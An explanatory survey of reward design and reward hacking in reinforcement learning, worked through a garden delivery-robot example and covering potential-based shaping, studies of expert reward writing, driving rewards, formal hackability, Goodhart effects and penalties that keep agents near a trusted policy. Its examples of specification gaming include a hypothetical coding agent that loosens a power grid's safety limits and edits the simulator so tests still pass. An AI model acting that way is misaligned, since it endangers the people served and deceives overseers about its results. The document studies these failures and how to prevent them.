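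Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain why the designer's own objective can be a poor training reward. In their experiments, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, the bird predicts no reward from any plan and moves at random. A bonus for actions it hasn't taken recently makes it search systematically. The bonus helped at intermediate planning depths and stopped helping at a depth of 8, where the bird can always foresee a worm.

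The effect was larger when the bird could plan without limit but couldn't see the worm until reaching it. Trained on the designer's own reward, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167. With the best mix of rewards, it ate one every 13 steps, and an agent that remembered where it had already looked ate one every 9.

That best mix gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird hadn't done recently. The weights compensate for the bird's poor memory and don't mean that the designer cared more about wandering than about worms. A more capable agent might need very different weights. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective.

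To solve the reward design problem, though, the designer must already have $F$. For the delivery robot, $F$ would have to include *c*, the value of the flowers, which the owner doesn't know. Once *c* is settled, the method can find a reward that trains the robot well. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust the reward while the agent is running instead of searching beforehand, but their method also needs an objective to improve.

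### Shaping that leaves the ranking alone

The obvious way to guide a navigating agent is to reward it for progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for heading the right way. They did not penalize it for riding away, so the agent rode in circles near the start and collected the reward on each lap.

The delivery robot example shows the same fault. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step that brings the robot closer to the door and nothing for a step away. The robot can then step forwards and back for a net reward of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, any number of times. Even without loops, the bonus changes the ranking of the routes. The door is at least 4 steps from the start, so the 10-step route must include 7 steps that bring the robot closer and 3 that take it further away. That route earns seven bonuses, while the short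 route earns four.

If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step away, the problem disappears:

| Behaviour | Original return | With 3 per step closer | With 3 per step closer and −3 per step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| Long route | 10 | 31 | 22 |
| Short route after 20 loops at the start | −24 | 48 | −12 |

The last column is the original return plus 12 in every row. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this works in general. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is, and adds to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

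$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

(This $F$ is the shaping bonus, not a fitness function.) In the garden, $\Phi$ is −3 times the distance to the door. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because the potential of every state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is 12 for the robot whatever it does on the way.

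The factor $\gamma$ makes this hold exactly under discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping forwards and back adds 2.28 to the return, but the delay reduces the bonuses still to come from 12 to 9.72, so the total is still 12. Since every policy gains the same constant from a given start, the bonuses preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. The condition about the end of a run matters in practice. If the designer cuts runs off after a time limit and leaves the potential as it was, a robot that stops near the door without delivering is rewarded for being close.

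Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, for any bonus without this form, there are an environment and an original reward for which the bonus makes a wrong policy the best one. Such a bonus may still work if the designer knows the environment well, but a designer who is unsure where the agent will run can't rely on it.

A potential helps more the better it estimates the return that the robot would earn from each state if it acted perfectly from then on. For a square $d$ steps from the door, that return is 20 − $d$. If the potential equals this return, every step along a shortest path has a shaped reward of −1 + 1 = 0 and every step away has −1 − 1 = −2, so a robot that looks only one step ahead finds the short route. But a designer who could write this potential would already have solved the problem. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) starts with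 an expert who knows the optimal policy and designs rewards to teach it quickly, and later has the agent design its own rewards without an expert. A designer without the solution can still use a rough guess such as distance, because a bad potential slows learning without changing the ranking of policies.

In 2003, Eric Wiewiora showed that, for a common family of learning algorithms, shaping rewards with a potential function has the same effect as using that function to set the agent's initial value estimates. Potential-based shaping is therefore close to Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about good play in the initial estimates.

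Such shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. If that reward leaves out the flowers, the robot will learn to trample them sooner. The theorem doesn't cover the bird's bonus for unusual actions, which depends on the bird's history and can change which policy is best. This may not matter for a limited agent, which may never find the best policy anyway. A bonus that changes the best policy can still improve how such an agent behaves, but the reward is then suited to that particular agent.

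### Rewards fitted to one learner

Booth and colleagues measured how closely a reward can become tied to the agent the designer tried it on. They call a reward *overfitted* if it does better than another reward with the algorithms and settings the designer tested, but worse across the wider range of algorithms and settings it might be used with.

They returned to the food-and-water grid and trained agents on 5,196 rewards, ten times each, with each training lasting 2,000 runs of 200 steps. They ranked the rewards by the number of steps agents spent without hunger, then changed one setting and compared the new ranking with the old one. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was the same, and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. Changing the discount factor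 gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials with this reward, the agent's average score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8, out of a possible 400,000. Averages from ten trials per reward are noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation, but the further trials show that some of the differences are real and large.

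The results for the learning rate and for different algorithms are cleaner evidence of overfitting than those for the discount factor, which is part of the task as well as a training setting. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written. Five of the six pairs of algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and PPO and A2C gave 0.25. For both PPO and A2C, the best reward was the plain task measure, which is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is.

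### Experts who score one step at a time

The 107 rewards came from a study in which Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to train the best agent they could. The participants came from four American research universities, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four numbers for the reward, thinking aloud as they worked. They knew exactly how the researchers would score the agent, and those who placed in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

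Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. 25 of the rewards were valid when the food and water were at adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were at opposite corners. Almost all participants (97%) shaped their reward, although they didn't need to, since every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain task measure.

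The main cause was that participants misunderstood what the reward numbers mean. To choose them, 83% of participants judged each situation by itself, giving the best the highest number and the worst the lowest. But the agent maximises its total reward, so a mildly good situation that it can stay in may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. This ranking of situations looks reasonable. But if the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns after ten steps of eating, a round trip earns roughly 9 × 0.3 on the way there, 10 × 1 at the food and 9 × −1 on the way back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, ignoring trips on which the agent becomes thirsty before it can eat. Standing at the water and drinking earns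 0.3 per step, so the best policy under this reward is to drink for ever.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and those who did could still fail. One warned aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. It failed when the food and water were at opposite corners.

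Many participants also discarded better rewards than the ones they submitted. The researchers used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward each person had tried. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier placements, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one algorithm. One person's early attempt scored about 138,000 with an algorithm called DDQN, while their final choice scored about 1,000.

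This was one small task, and most of the participants were students with limited time. An experienced team with a month would probably do better. But unlike most designers, the participants knew exactly what success was, and they still made errors in translating that objective into numbers.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, looked for similar errors in published research. They devised eight checks that a designer can make without training anything, or after looking at what the agent learned. A reward that fails any of the first five is faulty, while failing one of the last three is a warning. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and established the details of the reward for ten of them, mostly by writing to the researchers.

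| Check | What a failure looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a style of driving, with no argument that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | A crash halfway scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 failed |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than staying parked despite an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
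| Learnable loopholes | The agent learns bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, 1 mild one |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same result | No count given |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 whose designers described their process |
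| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 failed |

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, fails the check on preferences. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of increase in speed. It subtracts 2 for moving fully onto the pavement or into the opposite lane, and 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves out of its lane halfway and is wrecked earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. A parked car earns 0 and a successful trip earns 1,003. Most people would prefer the parked car to the wreck.

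Raising the damage weight above 501 would put the outcomes in the right order, but the reward would still tolerate too much risk. With a weight of 600, a crash scores about −99, and driving still beats staying parked even if nine trips in ten end in a crash. The weight would have to be about 10 million for driving and staying parked to break even at one crash in 10,000 trips. The two rewards that do put the outcomes in the right order have the same problem. Under them, driving beats staying parked if the car averages more than 1.02 km and 0.11 km between collisions, respectively. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 go about 2,000 times farther between collisions than the stricter of these thresholds.

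Some of the counts deserve less weight than others. Deciding what qualifies as shaping takes judgement, and so does deciding what a driving reward should cover. Knox and colleagues expected it to cover eight attributes, including passenger comfort and effects on people outside the car. The comparison between crashing and parking is much harder to dispute, although one of the seven rewards that ranked a crash above parking was for a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody.

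An untrained driving agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, it may learn never to move. A designer might therefore defend a small penalty as a help to learning. Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can have this effect, but they would treat it as a problem of guidance. The designer can set the true penalty at a level that would be right on a real road, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it to the true level as the driving improves, so that the agent ends up learning from the reward that defines success.

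Even an obvious attribute can be hard to define. If progress is measured by the fraction of the route completed, which is a natural choice, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi, as would most passengers. They also suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that designers don't have to invent a weight for each one. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. This replaces a guess about penalties with an estimate of what people will pay to avoid harm, though someone still has to decide whose willingness to pay to include in the estimate.

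### Stating goals instead

A designer who has trouble choosing reward numbers might do better to state the desired end state and let a planner find the shortest way to reach it. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*) compared the two methods in a study of fifteen people, most of whom had no training in AI. Participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each task, they wrote a goal, which was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and a reward, which was a table of scores for taking each action while a given fact was true.

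About 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right. The most common mistake with goals was to include facts from the middle of the task. A participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the video ended with the suitcase on the floor, which made the goal impossible to achieve. Including points for picking up the suitcase in a reward does not cause this problem.

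Most of the difference disappeared in follow-up studies. When the videos showed which facts stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a version that scored facts alone, without actions, both figures were 67%. When another fifteen people had to pick the behaviour a given goal or reward would produce, they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. People still preferred goals. Writing a reward took about 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal, and participants rated it as more demanding.

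These tasks were much easier to write rewards for than those of Booth and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to contradict theirs. The tasks were deterministic and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, so they couldn't fail like the bicycle that rode in circles or the agent that drank endlessly. The participants had also just watched a video of the behaviour they were supposed to produce. A designer who writes a reward because they don't know how the agent should behave has no such video. The study is therefore better evidence that people can write a reward for a known behaviour than that they can write one for an unknown behaviour.

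### Trial and error as engineering

A practising engineer may find all this unsurprising. Nobody designs a bridge or a web page correctly at the first attempt, and there is no obvious reason why a reward should be different. On this view, writing a reward, watching the agent and revising the numbers is just testing. (Some teams automate part of the work by trying a grid of penalty weights, or by having a language model write the reward, which later sections discuss.)

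The racing agent that Sony AI built for the video game *Gran Turismo* is a good example of the method working. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how the agent's designers first rewarded it for progress around the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. They found that an agent behind a fast opponent would follow rather than pass, because it earned plenty of reward for progress that way without risking a collision. They added a reward for passing, and the agent learned to overtake. It went on to beat champion players.

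Mathewson also describes OpenAI's agents for the team game *Dota 2*, whose reward combined several signals that experts on the game had chosen and weighted. When OpenAI tried a reward based only on winning or losing, without this shaping, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle.

Knox and colleagues make two exceptions to their criticism of trial and error. They accept it for tuning a shaping bonus kept separate from the true reward, and for cases where watching the agent teaches the designer something about the task. The passing reward fits the second case fairly well, because the designers wanted an agent that wins races and discovered that progress around the track wasn't the same as winning. But a bonus for each pass, without a matching penalty for being passed, would reward the agent for dropping back and overtaking again.

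Overfitting also matters less to a team like this than to researchers. A company that will only ever use the reward with one algorithm may not care that the reward works badly with others. Overfitting does harm when researchers use the same reward to compare algorithms, because the algorithm used to tune the reward has an unfair advantage. It also does harm when the team later changes its algorithm but keeps the old reward values. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a setting that the designer may tune freely. This takes little extra work, and the designer can check the tuned version against the fixed one.

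*Gran Turismo* was also an unusually good place to experiment. A crash does no damage, the finishing order shows who won, and the agent races in the same game in which it trained. A delivery robot or a real car has few of these advantages. Its designer can revise the reward only in response to faults that appear during testing, and those depend on where the tests take place. In the study by Booth and colleagues, the food and water moved to randomly chosen corners each time a participant trained a new agent. Participants tried about four rewards on average, and the food and water could be placed in twelve ways.

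## What happens when an agent optimises an imperfect reward

If testing misses a fault in a reward, further training makes the agent better at exploiting it. An agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object earned its learned reward without doing so, by placing itself between the object and the camera. An evolutionary search for an oscillator circuit produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected many such cases in a catalogue of *specification gaming*, another name for reward hacking. The catalogue shows what goes wrong but not how often, because people don't submit agents that behaved well.

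### When two rewards are hackable

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. So some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If there is no such change, the rewards are *unhackable*. A change that raises one return and leaves the other the same doesn't count as a conflict.

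Suppose the flower bed is worth *c* = 30 to the garden's owner. The short route then scores 16 on the written reward and 16 − 30 = −14 on the intended objective, while the long route scores 10 on both. Switching to the short route raises the written reward by 6 but lowers the intended objective by 24, so the two rewards are hackable.

At *c* = 4, leaving the flowers out of the written reward looked harmless. The written reward gives 0 for no delivery, 10 for the long route and 16 for the short one. The owner values them at 0, 10 and 12, which puts them in the same order, so the rewards are unhackable on these three policies. But suppose the robot takes the short route on 70% of days and stays in its shed on the others. Its average written return is 11.2 and its average value to the owner is 8.4, so it scores higher than the long route on the written reward but is worse for the owner.

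Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this always happens unless the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is easiest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of a run. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, they share a best policy and a worst policy. Under each reward, any other policy is as good as some lottery between those two. At *c* = 4, the long route matches a lottery with a 62.5% chance of the short route under the written reward (10/16) and an 83% chance under the owner's values (10/12). Any chance in between, such as 70%, gives a lottery that ranks above the long route under the written reward and below it under the owner's values. The conflict disappears only if the two percentages agree for every policy, and then the rankings are identical.

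A designer therefore can't make a reward safe for every policy by simplifying it. Potential-based shaping is safe because it preserves the whole ranking of policies, but almost any real omission is unsafe. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because the theorem applies to any set in which every action probability can vary a little. Many training algorithms search such sets because they adjust action probabilities in small steps.

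The result for finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, is weaker and more encouraging. If at least two of the policies behave differently, then for any reward there is another that is unhackable with respect to it, isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies identically. So some simplifications are safe, though not necessarily the natural ones. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values all three equally. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe. Rewarding only the attic isn't, because the robot would choose to clean the attic alone over both of the other rooms. Giving the same reward for each room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the last room is then worth more than the other two together. The designer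 therefore needs to know roughly what the omitted details are worth, which the garden's owner has not yet decided.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" because it counts policies with a low written return and a high true one, which training is unlikely to find. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. Two rewards can also be hackable even if no agent ever switches to a policy with a higher written return and a lower true one.

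### Measuring against a trusted policy

A designer can't use a definition that covers nearly every reward to decide which ones to worry about. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead define hackability relative to a *base policy*, whose behaviour the designer already knows and accepts. They reason that designers have some typical behaviour in mind and choose a reward that works for it. A written reward is a *correlated proxy* if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

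In one example, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers in a road simulator. Under ordinary human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. Cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, which speeds up highway traffic but prevents the drivers on the ramps from getting to work.

In the garden example, the base policy could be a human courier who takes the long route 90% of the time, takes the short route 1% of the time and fails to deliver the other 9%. Each delivery counts as a single action. At *c* = 30, the correlation between the written reward and the owner's values is 0.61, because failures score badly on both and tramplings are rare. The courier is worth an average of 8.9 per delivery to the owner, while a robot that maximises the written reward is worth −14, so the reward is hackable. At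 *c* = 4, the robot is worth 12 and the courier 9.1, so the reward is not hackable by this looser definition, although the same two rewards are hackable in the stricter sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the looser definition and proves that the rewards its repair method produces are not hackable under it.

However, even a bad reward can lead to an improvement over the base policy, here the courier, if that policy is poor enough. At *c* = 8, the robot's short route is worth 8, which is worse than the original courier. The same robot would be an improvement on a courier who loses half the parcels and is worth 5, even though the long route would have been worth 10.

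### Why more optimisation can lower the true return

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, it implies that training on a flawed reward will first improve the agent's behaviour and then, past some point, make it worse.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random, blended it with a second random reward in varying proportions, and optimised the blends with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of experiments, the true return peaked and then fell. Because the errors were random, this figure is a poor guide to how often a carefully written reward will fail. But the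 experiments do show that the effect can occur without a clever agent or an unusual environment.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop in true return geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. Return is linear in these coordinates, so each reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy roughly in the written reward's direction until it reaches a face. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the written reward's, the policy improves on both rewards up to that point. After that, training can only move the policy along the face, which may lower its true return.

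The garden example shows this with *c* = 20, which makes the true reward for the short route −4. Suppose the untrained robot delivers 10% of parcels by each route and fails to deliver the rest, and that training increases the two shares in proportion to their written rewards, 10 for the long route and 16 for the short one. By the time every parcel arrives, 41% go by the long route and 59% by the short one. The written return has risen from 2.6 to 13.6 and the true return from 0.6 to 1.7, because deliveries have replaced failures. With no failures left, the robot can increase its written return only by moving deliveries from the long route to the short one. It ends with a written return of 16 and a true return of −4.

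A designer could stop training at the corner. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop, using an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the written and true rewards. The rule stops training when the written return gained per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times the steepest possible rate. In this simplified garden, the rate drops to 22% of its initial value at the corner, so any $\theta$ from about 13° to 90° stops the robot there. If the limit is correct, the true return never falls during training. In the experiments, the rule eliminated every drop in true return.

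The rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the limit would begin to fall. If the flowers are worth only 2, the robot that stopped at the corner is worth 12.4 to its owner instead of 14. The owner also has to supply the limit $\theta$. At *c* = 2 the two rewards are about 4° apart, and at *c* = 30 they are more than 90° apart, so even the first stretch of training makes things worse. An owner who hasn't decided between those values can't give a useful limit, and the guarantee fails if the limit is too low.

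### Larger models and sudden changes

An agent can optimise its reward harder through more training or a larger neural network. In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied network size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand in four environments: traffic control, a simulated response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed rewards of three types and checked whether the true return fell as the agents became more capable.

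| Type of flaw | Example | Rewards that led to a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right quantities with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different quantity stands in for the intended one | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope: the right quantity over too small an area | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

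Among these nine rewards, getting a weight wrong did less harm than measuring the wrong thing. An owner may therefore do better by guessing a rough penalty for trampling than by leaving the penalty out, though the sample is too small to settle this.

In four of the five cases, the true return fell abruptly. Small networks in the traffic simulator learned to merge a car onto the highway, slightly slowing the cars already there. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such shifts *phase transitions*. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen good driving and no warning of the change. The true return also tended to fall when an agent could choose its actions more precisely or had better information, such as more frequent COVID tests. Most of the flawed rewards still correlated positively with the true ones, so the researchers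 hadn't picked absurd rewards.

Capability didn't always hurt. One *Riverraid* reward paid the agent to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. (A few agents instead found a bug that kept the plane parked at the start.)

What counts as a failure also depends on which reward the researchers label as true. In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues took the patient's expected costs as the true reward and the health risk as the flawed one. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it avoided. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the labels in the same kind of simulator, with the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritises saving money.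 Either choice could be right, depending on whether the patient can afford insulin. Both experiments show that optimising one objective can damage another.

### Limiting how far the agent searches

If the written reward is reliable only for familiar behaviour, a designer can ask the agent to improve on a trusted policy without moving far from it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on what this achieves. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the written one, $\pi_0$ the base policy, $r$ the correlation, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. For any policy $\pi$ that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

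$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right)$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in the states they reach and the actions they take there. It grows fast when $\pi$ often does things that $\pi_0$ rarely does. If the gain in written reward exceeds the distance term, the true return must have improved.

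A robot could copy the courier but deliver every parcel, 99% by the long route and 1% by the short one. At *c* = 30, $\chi^2$ is about 0.1, and the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.34 per delivery. The real improvement is 0.9. For a robot that always takes the short route, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

The designer can therefore train on the written return minus a penalty of $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Developers of language models more often use a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, another measure of distance, which increases more slowly when the agent does something rare. With a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$, the best policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each action by $e^{\tilde{R}/\alpha}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial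 Intelligence Algorithms*, models training on human feedback as this kind of exponential reweighting and argues that it can amplify errors in a learned reward.

*Quantilising*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the penalty with a random choice. The agent ranks the base policy's possible actions by written reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. This makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected harm is also at most $1/q$ times the base policy's.

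The table applies these methods to the courier, again treating each delivery as one action.

| Policy | Short route | Long route | No delivery | Value if c = 30 | Value if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 1% | 90% | 9% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Maximise the written reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | −14 | 14 |
| Chi-squared penalty, set for c = 30 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| KL penalty, α = 10 | 2% | 95% | 3% | 9.2 | 9.7 |
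| KL penalty, α = 2 | 18% | 82% | 0% | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| Quantilise, top half | 2% | 98% | 0% | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Quantilise, top tenth | 10% | 90% | 0% | 7.6 | 10.4 |

Each method beats the courier when the designer applies it strictly enough. At *c* = 30, the KL penalty and quantilising both do worse than the courier if the designer relaxes them too far, and the designer can't tell from the written reward how strict to be. The chi-squared penalty has a formula for its strength, but the formula requires $r$, which is 0.61 if *c* is 30 and above 0.99 if *c* is 2. A designer who is unsure of the flowers' value is therefore also unsure how strong to make the penalty.

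If the flowers turn out to be worth little, the cautious settings lose about 4 units of reward per delivery. The loss can be much larger when the good solution is one that almost nobody would think of. AlphaGo's move 37 had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played by a human. A quantiliser choosing from the top tenth of human moves would play it, on average, at most once in 1,000 games that reached the same position.

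*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any policy that reaches a set score. With a target of 10, both routes are acceptable, and the robot takes whichever it finds first. Only the short route is acceptable if the target is 12. To choose a useful target, the designer has to know what score a harmless policy can reach. Even then, the target does not favour the harmless policy over others that reach it.

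Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators, a small gardening grid and a language model trained on human preferences. In all five, the true return fell far below the base policy's without a penalty but rose above it with a chi-squared penalty on states and actions. The agent achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought in the diabetes simulator, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator. For each method, the researchers reported the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have.

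Penalising differences in actions alone worked less well. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in every decision, yet the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy, but each of their detectors did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

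### The argument that capable agents end in catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking did little damage, and designers could fix them once they noticed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that this won't last. The paper concerns *consequentialist* rewards, which depend on the outcome but not on how the agent produced it. Designers need such rewards for tasks they don't know how to do.

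The argument compares two agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, so it falls over and does little harm. The second understands its environment thoroughly but pursues a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. On this account, its competence makes it dangerous, because it will reshape the world skilfully without regard for what people need. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values these two agents achieve.

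Suppose a power company asks a highly capable coding agent to minimise outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. This puts the grid at risk of a huge blackout, but the agent also modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid these two tricks, but it would have to foresee any others to forbid them too.

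The main theorem puts a minimum on how much the written reward must convey. To keep the value of the result above a threshold $V$, it must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D(V \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome on purpose, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly more than the value achieved by pursuing an unrelated reward. $D$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V$ and $\varepsilon$, and roughly measures the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ arises because the chosen outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the reward has to identify many alternatives. For the coding agent, the paper suggests terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

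These figures are open to question. If $V$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. That is far less than the text used to train a large language model, but people would have to make at least 9 billion judgements to supply it by choosing between pairs of outcomes, since each choice carries at most one bit. Terabytes per outcome would be needed only if safe outcomes were vastly rarer than one in a million. A full record of everything the coding agent sees may take up terabytes, but most of it is irrelevant to safety, and the bound covers only the information needed to find some safe outcome.

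The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that people dislike trampled tulips reveals nothing about trampled roses. A second version lets outcomes form groups with the same value, but keeps the groups independent of each other. Real preferences have more structure. For example, a single principle about other people's property covers many cases. The paper's claim that $1/p$ stays large for groups also assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But at least one outcome in a broad group, such as "the robot stays in its shed and the garden is unchanged", is almost always attainable. If even one group is like this, $1/p$ falls to about 1 and the bound becomes much weaker.

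A more capable agent needs a much better reward if safe outcomes are rare and what people tell it about some outcomes doesn't carry over to others. Both conditions could hold for an agent that can bring about situations nobody has thought about, but no one has measured how far they do.

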